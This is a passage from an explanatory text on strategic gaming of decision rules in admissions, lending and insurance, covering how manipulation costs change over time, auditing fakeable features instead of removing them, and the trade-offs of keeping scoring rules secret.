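A false report is also harder to spot if it fits the rest of the record. An insurer that exaggerates a diagnosis could also report the conditions that usually accompany it. Its patients would then look sicker, and a method that compares insurers on similar patients would predict more diagnoses for it. This is an inference from the method's assumption that the other conditions are accurate. An outcome that the insurer cannot change, such as whether a patient dies, should be harder to use to disguise a false report.

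Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a related result for checks that catch large fakes more easily than small ones. Suppose the chance of detecting a fake is 0.4 times the square of its size. An agent who needs one extra point has a 40% chance of being caught if it inflates one feature by 1. If it inflates two features by 0.5 each, it has a 10% chance of being caught on each and a 19% chance overall. This tactic is limited because, with a fixed number of features, at least one fake has to be fairly large, and a sensitive enough check will catch it.

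### Manipulation costs that depend on earlier rules

A decision rule can itself change manipulation costs, so even an accurate estimate of them can go out of date. The shift to test-optional admissions changed the cost of test preparation for the next year's applicants. A college that measured costs before dropping the test could therefore be wrong about how easily applicants can manipulate the features it kept.

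Alhanouti and colleagues model a designer who chooses one rule this year and another next year. When choosing the first rule, the designer knows this year's costs but only a range for next year's, and that range depends on the first rule's weights. The designer learns the new costs before choosing the second rule. The method picks the first rule based on the sum of this year's error and the largest error that could result next year.

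To test this, they simulated 10,000 applicants using published data on SAT scores and extracurricular activities. They compared their method with one that ignores how the first rule affects later costs. Both methods used the actual costs in the second year, so any difference came from the first year's rule. The table shows averages per 100 applicants.

| | Anticipates changing costs | Ignores them |
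|---|---|---|
| Misjudged in the first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Misjudged in the second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who manipulated in the first year | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Unqualified applicants who manipulated in the first year | 13.4 | 24.6 |
| All applicants who manipulated in the second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The method reduced total errors over the two years from 49.7 to 34.2 by making manipulation harder in the second year. This burdened qualified applicants, many more of whom had to manipulate their features in the first year.

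The size of the improvement depends on an assumption about how manipulation costs change. In the simulation, putting more weight on a feature allows it to become cheaper to manipulate the next year, as might happen if a growing coaching industry becomes more efficient. But in the real admissions example, test preparation became cheaper when colleges put less weight on tests. If costs fall when a feature gets less weight, the same first-year rule could make gaming easier. A designer would need data on past costs to choose between these assumptions.

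### Auditing a feature instead of removing it

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that a designer often does not need to shrink or remove a feature if they can check what agents report. In their model, the designer chooses both a rule and an *audit profile*, which sets how often to detect fakes of each feature and how severely to punish them. An agent then has to weigh the expected loss from being caught along with the other downsides of faking.

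In one example, a loan applicant needs one more point to be accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 unit and being caught is worth −1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 units worse off than one who is accepted.

| How the applicant gains the point | Cost with no audits | Cost if 5% of fakes are caught | Cost if 40% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earning more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
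| Faking income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Faking assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At a detection rate of 5%, the applicant fakes the asset figure. At 40%, earning the credential is the best option, so the applicant does that instead. A 20% rate is enough to deter faking assets, which saves 0.4 units compared with earning the credential but loses 2 units if detected. Faking income saves 0.3 units, so a 15% rate is enough to deter it.

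The lender has to audit both features. If it checks only assets, the applicant fakes income for 0.3 units. Removing assets from the rule would also lead the applicant to fake income if they still needed one more point. When agents differ in which features they can fake, finding the best way to divide a fixed budget for checks is NP-hard, but it is manageable when there are only a few features to audit.

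Audits are most valuable when a feature predicts well but is easy to fake and has a maximum value. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are qualified and have the maximum value of 1 on this feature, while the other 60 have 0. Faking a 1 is worthwhile if it gets an applicant accepted, and the unqualified have no honest way to improve. Without audits, the lender must accept everyone or no one, because the unqualified can fake their way past any threshold that the qualified can meet. If accepting an unqualified applicant does as much harm as accepting a qualified one does good, the lender does better to reject everyone, and the feature is useless. With audits that deter faking, the lender can accept exactly the 40 qualified applicants.

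If the feature had no maximum, the lender could instead set the threshold too high for unqualified applicants to reach, as the school did when it required 150 books. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also prove that audits can never add more value than the information in the fakeable features is worth, so they do not recommend auditing weak predictors. Their argument against removing a fakeable feature applies when the feature is informative and the checks are affordable and fairly accurate.

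False alarms are another reason to limit audits. Once audits are frequent enough to deter faking, more of them only increase the number of honest people wrongly accused. In the model, agents respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the loss from being caught, so rare checks with severe penalties can deter faking as well as frequent checks with milder ones. The model predicts that a company that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer the first approach because it costs less. Society would do better with the second, since some of the people punished are innocent.

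These results come from theory and simulations, and they apply only to gaming that a check can expose. An auditor who verifies credit records would not catch someone who paid to join a stranger's account, because that person really is an authorised user.

### Keeping the rule secret

In the Kenyan experiment, rules predicted better when they were hidden, but secrecy can fail suddenly, as it did when a swindler worked out a lender's scoring system.

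Keeping a decision rule secret does not always reduce gaming, because agents can act on guesses about its weights. Björkegren and colleagues note that if agents care only about their average gain and guess the weights correctly on average, uncertainty does not change the average amount of gaming. Agents who dislike risk will game less, because they might put effort into a feature that turns out not to count.

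A hidden rule can even be less accurate than a public one if agents guess its weights differently. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a manipulation cost of 4. If the rule is public, everyone shifts the feature by 0.5 and gains 1 point, which the designer can subtract through the intercept. If the rule is hidden, half the agents might guess a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 4. The first group gains nothing and the second gains 2 points, so subtracting the average of 1 leaves every score wrong by 1 point. Secrecy would work much better if everyone guessed 0, because no one would shift the feature.

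In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that gaming can waste people's time and give some of them undeserved benefits. But they argue that regulators should not take an organisation's word that secrecy is necessary, because secrecy can also hide bias, poor design or choices that serve the organisation at the public's expense. They cite theoretical studies by Ghalme and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in which transparency can improve accuracy even though agents respond to the rule.

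Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that agents respond to how often they think audits happen and never overestimate that rate. Under these assumptions, hiding the true rate cannot deter more faking than announcing it would. Hiding it could help if people do overestimate the rate or especially dislike not knowing the risk.

Disclosure can also be partial. Cofone and Strandburg suggest giving different information to the people being scored, the public and competitors, depending on what each could do with it. An organisation could start by publishing its error rates for different groups, which would not help anyone game the rule. If the rates differed sharply, it would have to disclose more unless it could justify keeping the details secret.
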